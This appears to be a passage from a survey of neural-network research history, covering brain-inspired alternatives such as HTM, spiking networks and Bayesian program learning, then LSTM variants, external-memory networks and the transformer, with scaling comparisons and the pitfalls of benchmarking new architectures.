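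*Vanishing Activations* (2023) still credits capsules with the best results on toy datasets that test recognition from new viewpoints. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) builds on the 2017 design.

### Hierarchical temporal memory

Jeff Hawkins, who had designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to imitate the cortex more closely. Its method, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), replaces both backpropagation and the usual kind of unit.

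HTM uses sparse codes, in which only a few units are active at a time. The version Numenta compared with other methods has 2,048 columns of 32 cells, and each input activates 40 columns. There are about 10⁸⁴ ways to choose 40 columns, and two random choices share less than one column on average. The network can therefore make several predictions at once without mixing them up.

The active columns represent the current input, and the active cells within them represent what came before it. If the network has learned the sequences ABCD and XBCY, the letter C always activates the same columns. But it activates different cells after AB than after XB, so the network predicts D in the first case and Y in the second.

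Learning is local, so each connection changes according to the activity of the cells it joins. A cell that receives enough signals from recently active cells becomes "predictive". If its column is active at the next step, the prediction was right, and the cell strengthens its connections to the cells that were active just before and weakens the others. This kind of learning needs no error signal from the output, so the network can learn from each item as it arrives.

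Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model*, compared HTM with LSTMs and other methods:

- **Artificial sequences.** Only HTM and an LSTM that they regularly retrained on recent data reached perfect accuracy. When they swapped the endings of the sequences, HTM recovered much faster than the retrained LSTM. An LSTM that updated after every item also recovered quickly.
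- **Taxi demand in New York.** HTM predicted demand 2.5 hours ahead about as well as the LSTM. When Cui and colleagues altered the data to shift traffic from weekday mornings to nights, HTM's error fell back within about two weeks, while the LSTM's stayed high for much longer.
- **An artificial grammar.** The LSTM got 100% right, and HTM got 98.4%.
- **Damage.** HTM lost no accuracy when they removed up to 30% of its cells. The LSTM got worse quickly.

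These results support the claim that HTM adapts quickly, but the LSTM was a weak baseline with only 20 cells. HTM also did better when a sequence had four possible endings, but the LSTM had to express its prediction as a single point among the codes for all the symbols. Cui and colleagues acknowledged that giving each symbol its own output would solve this, but thought it would not work well with many symbols. Language models already did this with hundreds of thousands of words. HTM had not yet been tried on speech or video.

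Numenta promoted HTM mainly for spotting unusual events in data streams, such as signs in a machine's readings that it is about to fail. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics* (2016) reports that HTM scored between 58.6 and 69.4 out of 100 on Numenta's own benchmark of 58 streams, depending on how heavily the scoring penalised false alarms and missed events. The benchmark's first comparison, in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2015), included detectors from Etsy and Twitter but no deep networks.

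HTM research continued on a small scale, for example in *Enhancing Biologically Inspired Hierarchical Temporal Memory with Hardware-Accelerated Reflex Memory* (2025). Hawkins's group moved on to a broader theory of the cortex. In January 2025, Numenta announced that this work would become a separate nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project.

The project's first system, Monty, moves a small simulated sensor over an object and builds a three-dimensional model of it. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reports that Monty recognised 77 household objects with 98.6% accuracy in familiar orientations and 93% in new ones. It reached 88% after training on eight views of each object, about 600 examples in all. Leadholm and colleagues say Monty's learning compares favourably with that of deep networks in speed and in the computation it needs, but they do not claim that it is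 better overall. Monty saw one isolated object at a time in a simulator, so it has not yet been tested on anything as hard as ImageNet. The Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025) still listed building a platform and adding capabilities among the developers' goals for 2026.

### Spiking networks and neuromorphic chips

Real neurons communicate through brief pulses called spikes, and spiking networks imitate this. The timing of spikes carries information, as well as their number. For example, suppose a unit loses half its charge at each time step, each incoming spike adds 0.6, and the unit fires when its charge reaches 1. Three spikes in a row raise the charge to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, so the unit fires. If a spike arrives only on every second step, the charge never exceeds 0.8 and the unit doesn't fire.

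Neuromorphic chips run spiking neural networks. They are event-driven, meaning a unit computes only when a spike reaches it, and they keep weights close to the units that use them. Both features save energy.

Spiking networks had poor accuracy for a long time. Cui and colleagues wrote that they could recognise only relatively simple sequences and did not match other methods on real problems. A spike is all or nothing, so a small change in a weight usually makes no difference to the output, and the gradient is zero. Researchers got around this by training an ordinary network and converting it to a spiking one, or by replacing the spike with a smooth curve when calculating gradients. Both methods still relied on backpropagation.

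In 2016 Steven Esser and co-workers at IBM trained convolutional networks for TrueNorth, a chip with a million spiking neurons. The networks came close to the best accuracy of the time on eight image and speech datasets while using between 25 and 275 milliwatts. In 2018 Peter Blouw and co-workers tested a small network that detects one spoken phrase. On Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi, the network was as accurate as on ordinary hardware and used less energy per decision than on any other chip they tried. Such results show that these chips can save energy, but not that they improve accuracy or reduce the amount of data needed.

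Some researchers have kept the local learning too. In *Sequence learning, prediction, and replay in networks of spiking neurons*, Bouhadjar, Wouters and colleagues (2021) rebuilt HTM's sequence memory with spiking neurons and local learning rules. But the usual argument for neuromorphic hardware is still efficiency. In The Transmitter's *How neuromorphic computing could improve AI* (2026), the researcher Mihai Petrovici argues that the hardware can make AI and brain simulations run faster and use less energy.

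### Substitutes for backpropagation

Backpropagation is hard to reconcile with what biologists know about the brain. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, describe two serious objections to the idea that the brain uses it. The backward signals would need connections with exactly the same strengths as the forward ones. These signals would also have to carry errors without affecting the neurons' normal activity, which does not fit any known kind of feedback in the brain.

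The Boltzmann machine, which David Ackley, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published in 1985, needs no separate error signals, although each connection still has the same weight in both directions. Its units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the units they connect to. Training compares the machine's behavior when some units are fixed to match a training example with its behavior when it runs freely. If two units are on together 60% of the time in the first case and 45% in the second, the weight between them increases in proportion to the difference, 0.15.

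This rule is simple and local, but the machine has to run for a long time before these percentages settle. A restricted version, with no connections within a layer, trained much faster and became the building block of Hinton's deep belief networks in 2006. Researchers largely dropped it a few years later, when they found backpropagation could train deep networks without it. Hinton's work on the Boltzmann machine earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

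**Feedback alignment** sends errors backward through the network, as backpropagation does, but uses fixed random weights instead of the forward weights. Suppose a hidden unit feeds an output through a weight of 0.5, and the output should rise by 0.2. Backpropagation sends back 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. With a random feedback weight of 0.3, feedback alignment sends back 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which still moves the hidden unit in the right direction. A feedback weight of −0.3 would move it in the wrong direction at first, but the forward weights tend to align with the feedback weights during training, which makes the signals more useful.

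**Target propagation** gives each layer a target for its activity instead of an error. A second set of connections learns to reverse each layer's computation, so the network can work backwards from the right answer. If a layer doubles its input of 3 to produce 6, and its target is 8, then its input should be 4. If the learned reversal is slightly wrong and turns 8 into 4.2 and 6 into 3.2, the plain method sets the input's target to 4.2. A variant called difference target propagation adds the difference between these two results, 1.0, to the original input of 3 and gets 4.

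Bartunov and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, tested these methods on harder images than anyone had before. In their networks, each unit takes input from a small part of the image, as in a convolutional network, but has its own weights, because the brain has no known way to keep weights identical across many neurons. They chose network designs that suited target propagation, then tuned the settings for each method separately, including backpropagation.

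On MNIST, target propagation was only slightly worse than backpropagation. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, although feedback alignment did fairly well there. On ImageNet all the substitutes did very badly:

| Training method | Error with one guess | Error with five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, convolutional network | 63.9% | 40.2% |
| Backpropagation, no shared weights | 71.4% | 49.1% |
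| Feedback alignment | 93.1% | 82.5% |
| Difference target propagation, best version | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| Difference target propagation without any gradients | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| Random guessing | 99.9% | 99.5% |

One problem with target propagation is that the correct label contains so little information. The label "dog" is the same for every picture of a dog, so working backwards from it gives similar targets for very different pictures. The original method avoided this by using an ordinary gradient for one layer near the output, but Bartunov and colleagues wanted to remove that gradient.

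The comparison's setup favored target propagation and did not show backpropagation at its best. Bartunov and colleagues had made the networks smaller and left out some standard components so that they would fit on their hardware and suit target propagation. AlexNet, which was trained with backpropagation, had an error of about 18% with five guesses. Bartunov's team also warned that it was too early to say the substitutes could never work on ImageNet, because researchers had spent years finding designs and settings that work with backpropagation.

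Later that year, *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) reported much better results on ImageNet, close to those of backpropagation, with a rule called sign-symmetry. Its feedback weights have the same signs as the forward weights but not the same sizes. This weakened the conclusion that only exact gradients would work. But the rule is nearly a copy of backpropagation, and it doesn't explain how a brain would keep the signs matched.

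Researchers are still working on more distant substitutes. In 2025 Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained networks with more than 100 layers using predictive coding, in which each layer adjusts its activity to reduce errors in predicting the next. They trained these networks only on simple classification tasks.

### Learning a character from one example

In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published Bayesian program learning (BPL), an attempt to imitate how people learn rather than how neurons work. BPL represents a handwritten character as a small program for drawing it, which specifies the pen movements in each stroke and where the strokes meet. For example, a "T" and a "+" can have the same two strokes joined in different places. Running the program again with slight random changes produces another example of the character.

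BPL first uses recordings of people drawing to learn which strokes and joins are common. Given a new character, it searches for programs that could have drawn it. To judge whether another image shows the same character, it calculates how likely those programs are to produce that image.

The test was Omniglot, a set of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In the main task, a person or program sees one example of an unfamiliar character and has to find it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Lake and colleagues give these error rates:

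| Learner | After studying 30 alphabets | After studying 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | at most 4.5% | not applicable |
| BPL | 3.3% | about 4.2% |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | not given |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network, trained for one-example tasks | 13.7% | 30.1% |

The figure for people is only a rough guide, because they had not studied the 30 alphabets and had no incentive to do well. It is clearer that BPL needed less data than the neural networks. Given five alphabets (146 characters), it made less than a third as many errors as either network given all 30 (964 characters).

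The recursive cortical network came from Vicarious, a company co-founded by Dileep George, who had earlier co-founded Numenta with Hawkins. It is a graphical model that represents a letter mainly by its outline. Small pieces of the outline can shift, but links between neighbouring pieces keep the line connected. The model first finds letters that might be present, then returns to the image to assign marks to letters. This helps with CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites displayed to tell people from programs, because their letters often overlap.

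In 2017 George and co-workers reported that the model solved 66.6% of the puzzles from reCAPTCHA, a widely used CAPTCHA service. On a separate test of reading text in photographs, it outperformed neural networks while using about one three-hundredth as much training data. Google researchers had already reported 99.8% accuracy on reCAPTCHA's hardest category with a neural network, but it was trained on far more data.

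Both systems needed little data because their designers had supplied much of the knowledge. BPL assumes that a pen made the image, and it learns from recordings of pen movements. Nobody has such recordings for photographs of dogs, or a short program that draws all the ways a dog can look. The recursive cortical network works best on objects with clear outlines, such as letters. Lake and colleagues called BPL's built-in assumptions controversial but "so far necessary" for learning from so little. To apply either method to another subject, researchers would have had to find new assumptions that worked as well. Alphabet bought Vicarious in 2022, and some of its researchers joined DeepMind.

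### The Omniglot review and what came after

In their 2019 review, Lake and colleagues found progress on recognising characters from one example, but much of it was on an easier version of the task. Many researchers had their networks choose among characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart than characters from the same one. A prototypical network had an error rate of 4.0% on that version, against 13.7% on the original.

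Researchers also rotated characters to create four times as many training classes. This lowered the prototypical network's error rate on characters from the same alphabet to 6.0%. By 2019, another network, trained with random distortions as well, had reduced the error rate to 1.5%, lower than BPL's or people's. Lake and colleagues objected that this did not show that networks learned as people do, because most people know only one or a few alphabets.

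Recognition was only one of Omniglot's five tasks. The others were to work out how someone drew a character, draw a new example, invent a character for a given alphabet, and invent one freely. BPL could do all five. When judges tried to tell its new examples from people's, they were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 59% of the time when they compared the strokes BPL had inferred with those of people. No new system had attempted all five tasks, and Lake and colleagues concluded that neural networks were still far from human-like learning of characters.

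The gap in recognition closed soon afterwards. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) describes a neural network designed to compare parts of two images. The network exceeded human accuracy on the original task without artificial training data, although it still learned from 30 alphabets.

Researchers have since tried to give neural networks the abilities that BPL had by design. In 2023 Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small artificial languages. It could then combine newly learned words about as systematically as people do. In 2025 Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used a similar method to transfer the assumptions of a Bayesian model into a neural network, which could then learn simple formal languages from few examples.

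Despite these disappointing results, supporters of brain-inspired designs can argue that the brain proves a more data-efficient learner is possible. Bartunov and colleagues add that people learn many complex tasks that have little to do with their evolution, which suggests that the brain has a powerful general method of learning. This is a good argument that such a learner can exist, but it doesn't identify which features of the brain matter. HTM copied the brain's columns and neuromorphic chips copied its spikes, but neither has matched human learning. Lake and colleagues stress that people never learn anything from scratch, so some of a child's advantage over an untrained network may come from what the child already knows or has inherited, rather than from a better learning rule.

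## New designs within neural networks, from LSTM variants to the transformer

Most neural-network researchers of the 2010s kept backpropagation and looked for a better architecture. For text and speech, they tried to improve on the LSTM, a recurrent network published in 1997. Two large searches for a better recurrent design found nothing that clearly beat it. The transformer, which did replace the LSTM, removed the recurrent loop.

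### Why plain recurrent networks lose the gradient

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step. Backpropagation trains it by treating each step as a layer, so a text of 100 words becomes a network 100 layers deep. The error signal from the last word has to pass back through all the layers to reach the first word.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out how the signal changes on the way. In the simplest case, a single linear unit, each step multiplies the signal by the recurrent weight w, so 100 steps multiply it by w¹⁰⁰. That is about 0.00003 if w is 0.9 and about 14,000 if w is 1.1. A sigmoid unit also multiplies the signal by the slope of its curve, which is at most 1/4, so the signal vanishes for any weight smaller than 4. Layers with many units behave in much the same way, with a matrix in place of w.

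Clipping is a simple remedy for exploding gradients. If the gradient is longer than a set limit, the training program shrinks it to that limit and keeps its direction. With a limit of 5, for example, the gradient (30, 40), which has length 50, becomes (3, 4).

Vanishing gradients are harder to deal with because the total gradient may look normal. It is the sum of contributions from recent and distant words, and only those from distant words vanish. A plain recurrent network therefore learns short-range patterns easily but barely learns long-range ones, as Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) explain in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*.

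### The LSTM's gates

The LSTM stores information in cells and changes their contents mainly by addition. *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) gives the equations of the most common version. The form below leaves out minor extra connections called peepholes. In it, xₜ is the input at step t, yₜ₋₁ is the layer's previous output, σ is the sigmoid, and tanh is a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1. Each line with a W has its own weights and biases.

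- **New content:** z = tanh(W₁xₜ + R₁yₜ₋₁ + b₁). This is what the cell might store.
- **Input gate:** i = σ(W₂xₜ + R₂yₜ₋₁ + b₂). It sets how much of the new content enters the cell.
- **Forget gate:** f = σ(W₃xₜ + R₃yₜ₋₁ + b₃). It sets how much of the old content stays, from 0 for none to 1 for all.
- **Output gate:** o = σ(W₄xₜ + R₄yₜ₋₁ + b₄). It sets how much of the cell's content the rest of the network receives.
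- **Cell:** cₜ = f × cₜ₋₁ + i × z.
- **Output:** yₜ = o × tanh(cₜ).

For example, suppose a cell contains 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.1 and the new content is −0.5. The cell then contains 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67. With an output gate of 0.5, its output is about 0.29.

Each backward step along this direct path from cell to cell multiplies the error signal only by f. If f stays at 0.99, about 37% of the signal remains after 100 steps. Jozefowicz and colleagues stress that a plain recurrent network can represent anything an LSTM can. The LSTM's advantage is that gradient descent can find good weights for it.

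The 1997 LSTM had no forget gate. Felix Gers and co-workers added one in 2000 so that a cell could clear itself, but this made the starting weights more important. With small random weights and a bias of 0, the forget gate starts at about 0.5, and the signal shrinks to about a millionth after 20 steps. With a bias of 1, the gate starts at about 0.73, and roughly 2,000 times as much of the signal remains. Gers and co-workers had recommended a higher starting bias, but fifteen years later Jozefowicz and colleagues found that many users did not know about it. They warned that a researcher who left it out might wrongly conclude that the LSTM could not learn long-range patterns.

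### Two searches for a better recurrent network

The LSTM looked like an arbitrary collection of parts, so a better design seemed likely to exist. Greff and colleagues compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each with one change, on three tasks: identifying speech sounds, reading handwriting from pen movements, and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. They trained each design with 200 random choices of settings per task, for a total of 5,400 runs that took about 15 years of processor time.

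None of the variants was significantly better than the standard LSTM. Removing either the forget gate or the tanh on the cell's output made results significantly worse on all three tasks. Removing either the input gate or the output gate made results worse on speech and handwriting but not on music. Dropping the peepholes made no significant difference, and neither did using a single gate for input and forgetting, so that the cell forgets exactly as much as it takes in.

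The gradient step size mattered far more than most of these changes. It accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in test results, so a careless choice could easily make a change look like an improvement or hide a real one. One of the five authors, Jürgen Schmidhuber, co-invented the LSTM, but every design had the same number of trials. The networks were small, with at most 200 cells per layer, and none of the tasks was language modelling.

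Jozefowicz and colleagues searched much more widely. Their program kept a list of the 100 best designs found so far, starting with only the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). The GRU is a simpler design with two gates that Kyunghyun Cho and co-workers had introduced in 2014. The program repeatedly picked a design from the list and altered it at random, for instance by replacing an addition with a multiplication. Each new design first had to read five letters and repeat them. About 1,000 of the 10,000 candidates passed this test, and the program tried each with 220 settings on average.

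The three main tasks were adding and subtracting numbers with irrelevant letters mixed in, predicting the next character of artificial XML code, and predicting the next word of newspaper text. The last column of the table gives results for larger networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training to keep the network from memorising its examples.

| Design | Arithmetic, accuracy | XML, accuracy | News text, perplexity |
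|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 29.5% | 32.1% | 97.7 |
| LSTM without a forget gate | 29.3% | 23.4% | 100.8 |
| Standard LSTM | 89.2% | 42.5% | 81.4 |
| LSTM with a forget-gate bias of 1 | 90.2% | 44.4% | 79.8 |
| GRU | 89.6% | 46.0% | 91.7 |
| MUT1, a design from the search | 92.1% | 47.5% | 94.6 |

No design beat both the LSTM and the GRU under all conditions. MUT1 did best on arithmetic and XML but was much worse than the LSTM on news text. Changing the starting value of one bias improved the LSTM on all three tasks and closed most of its gap with the GRU on XML, so part of the GRU's apparent advantage had come from a poor starting value in the LSTM.

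Jozefowicz and colleagues concluded that any much better architectures were "not trivial to find". They acknowledged that their search had produced only close relatives of the designs it started from. A stricter limit was that every candidate had to compute its next state from its previous state and the current input, so the search could not have produced a network with direct access to earlier words. The result was good evidence that the LSTM was hard to beat among recurrent networks of this type, but it provided little evidence about other architectures.

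### Networks with a separate memory

An LSTM can store only what fits in its cells, and doubling the number of cells roughly quadruples the number of recurrent weights. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) separated memory from computation, as an ordinary computer does. Their neural Turing machine has a neural network, called the controller, that can read from and write to a table of numbers. Adding rows to the table does not require a larger controller.

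A computer reads one address at a time, but a jump from one address to another has no gradient. The neural Turing machine therefore uses soft addressing, which means that it reads a little from every row:

r = Σ wᵢMᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the content of row i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. To write, the controller partly erases each row and then adds something to it:

new Mᵢ = Mᵢ × (1 − wᵢe) + wᵢa

In this formula, e sets how much to erase and a is what to add. Suppose two rows contain 5 and 2, and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Reading gives 4.7 instead of 5. Writing an 8 with full erasure changes the first row to 7.7 but also changes the second from 2 to 2.6. Small errors like these can add up over many steps.

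The controller can choose the weights by content or by location. To search by content, it produces a vector called a key. The machine compares the key with every row, and a softmax turns the similarities into weights. To move by location, it shifts the previous weights by one or more rows, which lets it step through a list in order. An imprecise shift might leave 80% of the weight on the right row and 10% on each neighbour. The machine then sharpens the weights, for example by squaring and rescaling them, which raises the right row's share to 97%.

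Graves and colleagues tested the neural Turing machine on five artificial tasks, including copying, sorting and recalling the item that followed a given one. *Survey of reasoning using Neural networks* (2017) describes a test in which a network that had learned to copy sequences of length 20 had to copy sequences of length 100. The machine copied the longer sequences fairly well, which suggests that it had learned something like a copying procedure. According to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015), an LSTM without external memory did not generalise well to longer inputs.

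The same group at DeepMind presented a more elaborate version, the differentiable neural computer, in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016). It kept track of which memory rows were free and the order in which it had filled them. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) lists its tasks, which included answering questions about generated stories and family trees, finding routes on the London Underground, and solving a block puzzle. During training on random maps, it learned to follow a list of directions with 98.8% accuracy, while the best LSTM reached only 37% on the easiest version of that task.

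The achievement was learning to do this from examples. Scientific American pointed out that none of it would be impressive for a program written for the purpose.

These networks were slow to train, partly because soft addressing involves every row of memory at every step. A later version that used only a few rows at a time ran more than 400 times faster with 2,000 rows. Backpropagation also requires the memory's contents from each step, and the steps have to run in order.

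Training could also fail. *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines* (2015) reports that training often converged, but not always, even with a small memory, and attributes some of the machine's faults to how it organised its memory. A likely reason for the failures is that reading from memory helps only if the network has already written something useful there, and a network with random weights has not.

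External-memory networks did best on tasks that already had simple, exact algorithms. In translation and language modelling, researchers found that a network could get much of the benefit of external memory by using soft attention to read a record of its own inputs, without learning where to write.

### Attention as an addition to recurrent networks

In 2014 a typical neural translation system used two recurrent networks. The first read the source sentence and compressed it into one vector, and the second produced the translation from that vector. This worked poorly for long sentences because the vector was the same size regardless of the sentence's length.

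Dzmitry Bahdanau, Cho and Yoshua Bengio kept the first network's vector for every source word. Before producing each word of the translation, the second network took an average of these vectors, weighted toward the source words most relevant at that point. They called this attention. Attention is the same operation as the neural Turing machine's soft read, but the memory has one row for each source word and nothing overwrites it. On English-to-French translation, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8.

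Attention soon became common, but nearly always as part of a recurrent network, as Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) note in *Attention Is All You Need*. They removed the recurrent network, kept the attention, and called the result the transformer.

### How the transformer computes attention

To get each position's query, key and value, the transformer multiplies the position's vector by three learned matrices. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all positions gives the matrices Q, K and V. Vaswani and colleagues define attention as

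Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of each key. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key.

Suppose keys have a length of 4, and one position's query has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with three keys. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the three values are 10, 20 and 30, the output is about 14.2.

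The division keeps the softmax from becoming too extreme. The 2017 transformer used keys of length 64, and the dot products of random vectors of that length typically have a size of about 8. Without the division, the softmax would often put nearly all the weight on one position, and its gradient would then be close to zero.

Each layer of the transformer runs eight such calculations, called heads, in parallel so that it can attend to different things at once. It then passes the vector at each position through a small ordinary network. Attention does not account for word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of numbers to each word's vector to represent the word's position.

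### Why attention trains in parallel

A recurrent network cannot compute its state at the 500th word until it has computed its state at the 499th. Graphics chips are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, and this step-by-step dependence leaves much of their capacity unused. In a transformer, each position's query, key and value depend only on the layer below, so one matrix multiplication handles every position. The number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers (six in each half of the 2017 model), not on the length of the text.

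This works in training because the complete text is already available. A mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero, so the model has to predict the next word and can't copy it. A transformer still has to generate text one word at a time.

Attention also shortens the error signal's path. In a recurrent network, the signal must pass through 100 steps between two words 100 positions apart, while attention connects them directly within a layer.

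The drawback is that an attention layer compares every position with every other. For a text of n words and vectors of length d, it needs on the order of n² × d operations, and a recurrent layer needs n × d². With vectors of length 512, a 50-word sentence takes about 1.3 million operations with attention and 13 million with a recurrent layer. A 5,000-word text takes about 13 billion with attention and 1.3 billion with a recurrent layer. Translation usually involves single sentences, so it was a favourable task for introducing the transformer.

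### The translation results of 2017

Vaswani and colleagues tested two sizes of transformer on standard translation datasets. The table compares them with Google's earlier LSTM system, GNMT, and with ConvS2S, which used convolutions. Training compute is the estimated number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs.

| System | English–German, BLEU | English–French, BLEU | Cost, English–German | Cost, English–French |
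|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Several GNMT models combined | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Several ConvS2S models combined | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The large transformer trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips, and the small one for twelve hours. On English-to-German translation, the large transformer scored 3.8 points higher than a single GNMT model with about the same amount of computation. On English to French, it scored 1.9 points higher with about a sixth of the computation. The small transformer did worse than the older systems on English to French, but its training used only a small fraction of the computation theirs did.

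As with the speech recognisers of 2012, the older system came from a company that had strong reasons to make it work well. The comparison included the computation used in training, but it was not fully controlled, because the transformer used training techniques that not all of the older systems shared. Later retests examined how much of its lead came from those techniques. Other researchers still adopted the transformer quickly, and by the end of 2018 it was the basis of OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT.

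### LSTMs and transformers at larger sizes

The translation results did not show whether the transformer's lead would grow or shrink in larger models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), gave an early answer for language modelling. The team trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and trained LSTMs on the same text with the same maximum context of 1,024 tokens.

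With the same number of parameters, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did. They fell behind on later tokens because they stopped gaining from additional context after about 100 tokens, while the transformers kept improving. The LSTM reduces the vanishing-gradient problem but still has to store all its information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size state.

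Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the transformer's shape mattered much less. With the number of parameters fixed, varying its ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected performance only slightly. A recurrent version, which uses the same layer repeatedly, did slightly better for its number of parameters but slightly worse for the computation it used.

They compared LSTMs and transformers by number of parameters. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later compared them by the computation needed for training, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain other researchers' estimate that better methods had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, so that a model trained with 2023 methods would need 1/22,000 of the computation to match one trained with 2012 methods.

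Gundlach and colleagues first tested the smaller improvements of the period, such as new activation functions and ways of representing position. Most of these reduced the required computation by less than half, and all together by less than a factor of ten. Next they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, none with more than 30 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results of each. The measure was loss, the logarithm of perplexity. They assumed that no model could get below a loss of 1.9 on their text, because language is partly unpredictable. With C as the training computation in FLOPs, the curves were:

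- LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067
- Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

The transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as computation grows. Take an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOPs, a very small amount. Its loss is 39.7 × (10¹⁶)^−0.067, or about 3.36, above the minimum. Setting the transformer's formula equal to 3.36 and solving for C gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, so the transformer needs only a seventh of the computation. The same calculation for larger budgets gives:

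| Computation for the LSTM | Loss above the minimum | Computation for an equally good transformer | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOPs | 3.36 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | about 7 times |
| 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 2.12 | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | about 50 times |
| 10²² FLOPs | 1.33 | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | about 340 times |

The gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. The last two rows are extrapolations, since the experiments used far less than 10¹⁹ FLOPs per model.

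Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical budget for a notable model of 2023. They estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since the LSTM, including a factor of 352 from the switch to the transformer. Because gains multiply, they compared logarithms, and by that measure the switch accounts for 72% of the total. Another 16% came from a better balance between model size and training data, which DeepMind researchers worked out in 2022.

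The size of the gain is very uncertain. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the estimated total would be 485 or about 36,000 times, respectively. Gundlach and colleagues searched for good step sizes in a similar way for both architectures, but they acknowledged that researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Their LSTM also had only one layer, although a two-layer version did worse.

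The training passages were only 128 tokens long, which may have biased the result in the LSTM's favor, since Kaplan and colleagues had found it weakest on long contexts. But the LSTM's error signals went back only 32 tokens, which limited what it could learn even from these short passages.

Researchers also disagree about whether architecture changes the exponent. Several earlier studies found that a better architecture improved performance by about the same factor at every size, but in a 2021 study of speech, Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found a larger exponent for transformers than for LSTMs. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support both positions. The transformer's exponent was clearly larger than the LSTM's, but undoing several later improvements to the transformer changed its exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089.

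Researchers can easily underestimate an improvement that grows with scale if they test it only at a small size. Gundlach and colleagues add that some designs might even do worse than their rivals at small sizes and better at large ones. A researcher without a large computing budget would then have no reason to keep them.

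## What happened when proposed designs were retested under equal conditions

Small tests can hide real improvements, but most of the reported gains shrank or vanished when several groups retested published designs with the same data, code and computing budget for each. The best recent evidence of a gain over the plain transformer comes from models that keep some attention layers and replace the rest with a new kind of recurrent layer.

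### How researchers can report a gain that is not there

A baseline can be badly tuned because researchers often copy its settings or results from an older paper. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) reports a perplexity of 76.3 on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, for an LSTM of 24 million weights with settings tuned for a different text. An LSTM of the same size and depth reached 65.9 after tuning on WikiText-2 itself.

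A new design may do better only because it does more arithmetic. For example, models that predict grammatical structure along with words process extra symbols, which can make a text about 2.4 times as long. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) controls for this by comparing them with ordinary transformers that process one or two meaningless "pause" symbols after every token, which add computation steps without adding grammatical information.

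Two training runs of the same design can differ by chance. When Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with new random seeds, which set the starting weights, perplexity typically varied by about 0.4 to 0.5, and they considered only gaps of at least 1.0 reliable. Testing many designs makes a lucky result more likely. If 19 designs all equal the baseline and each has a 5% chance of seeming different, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%.

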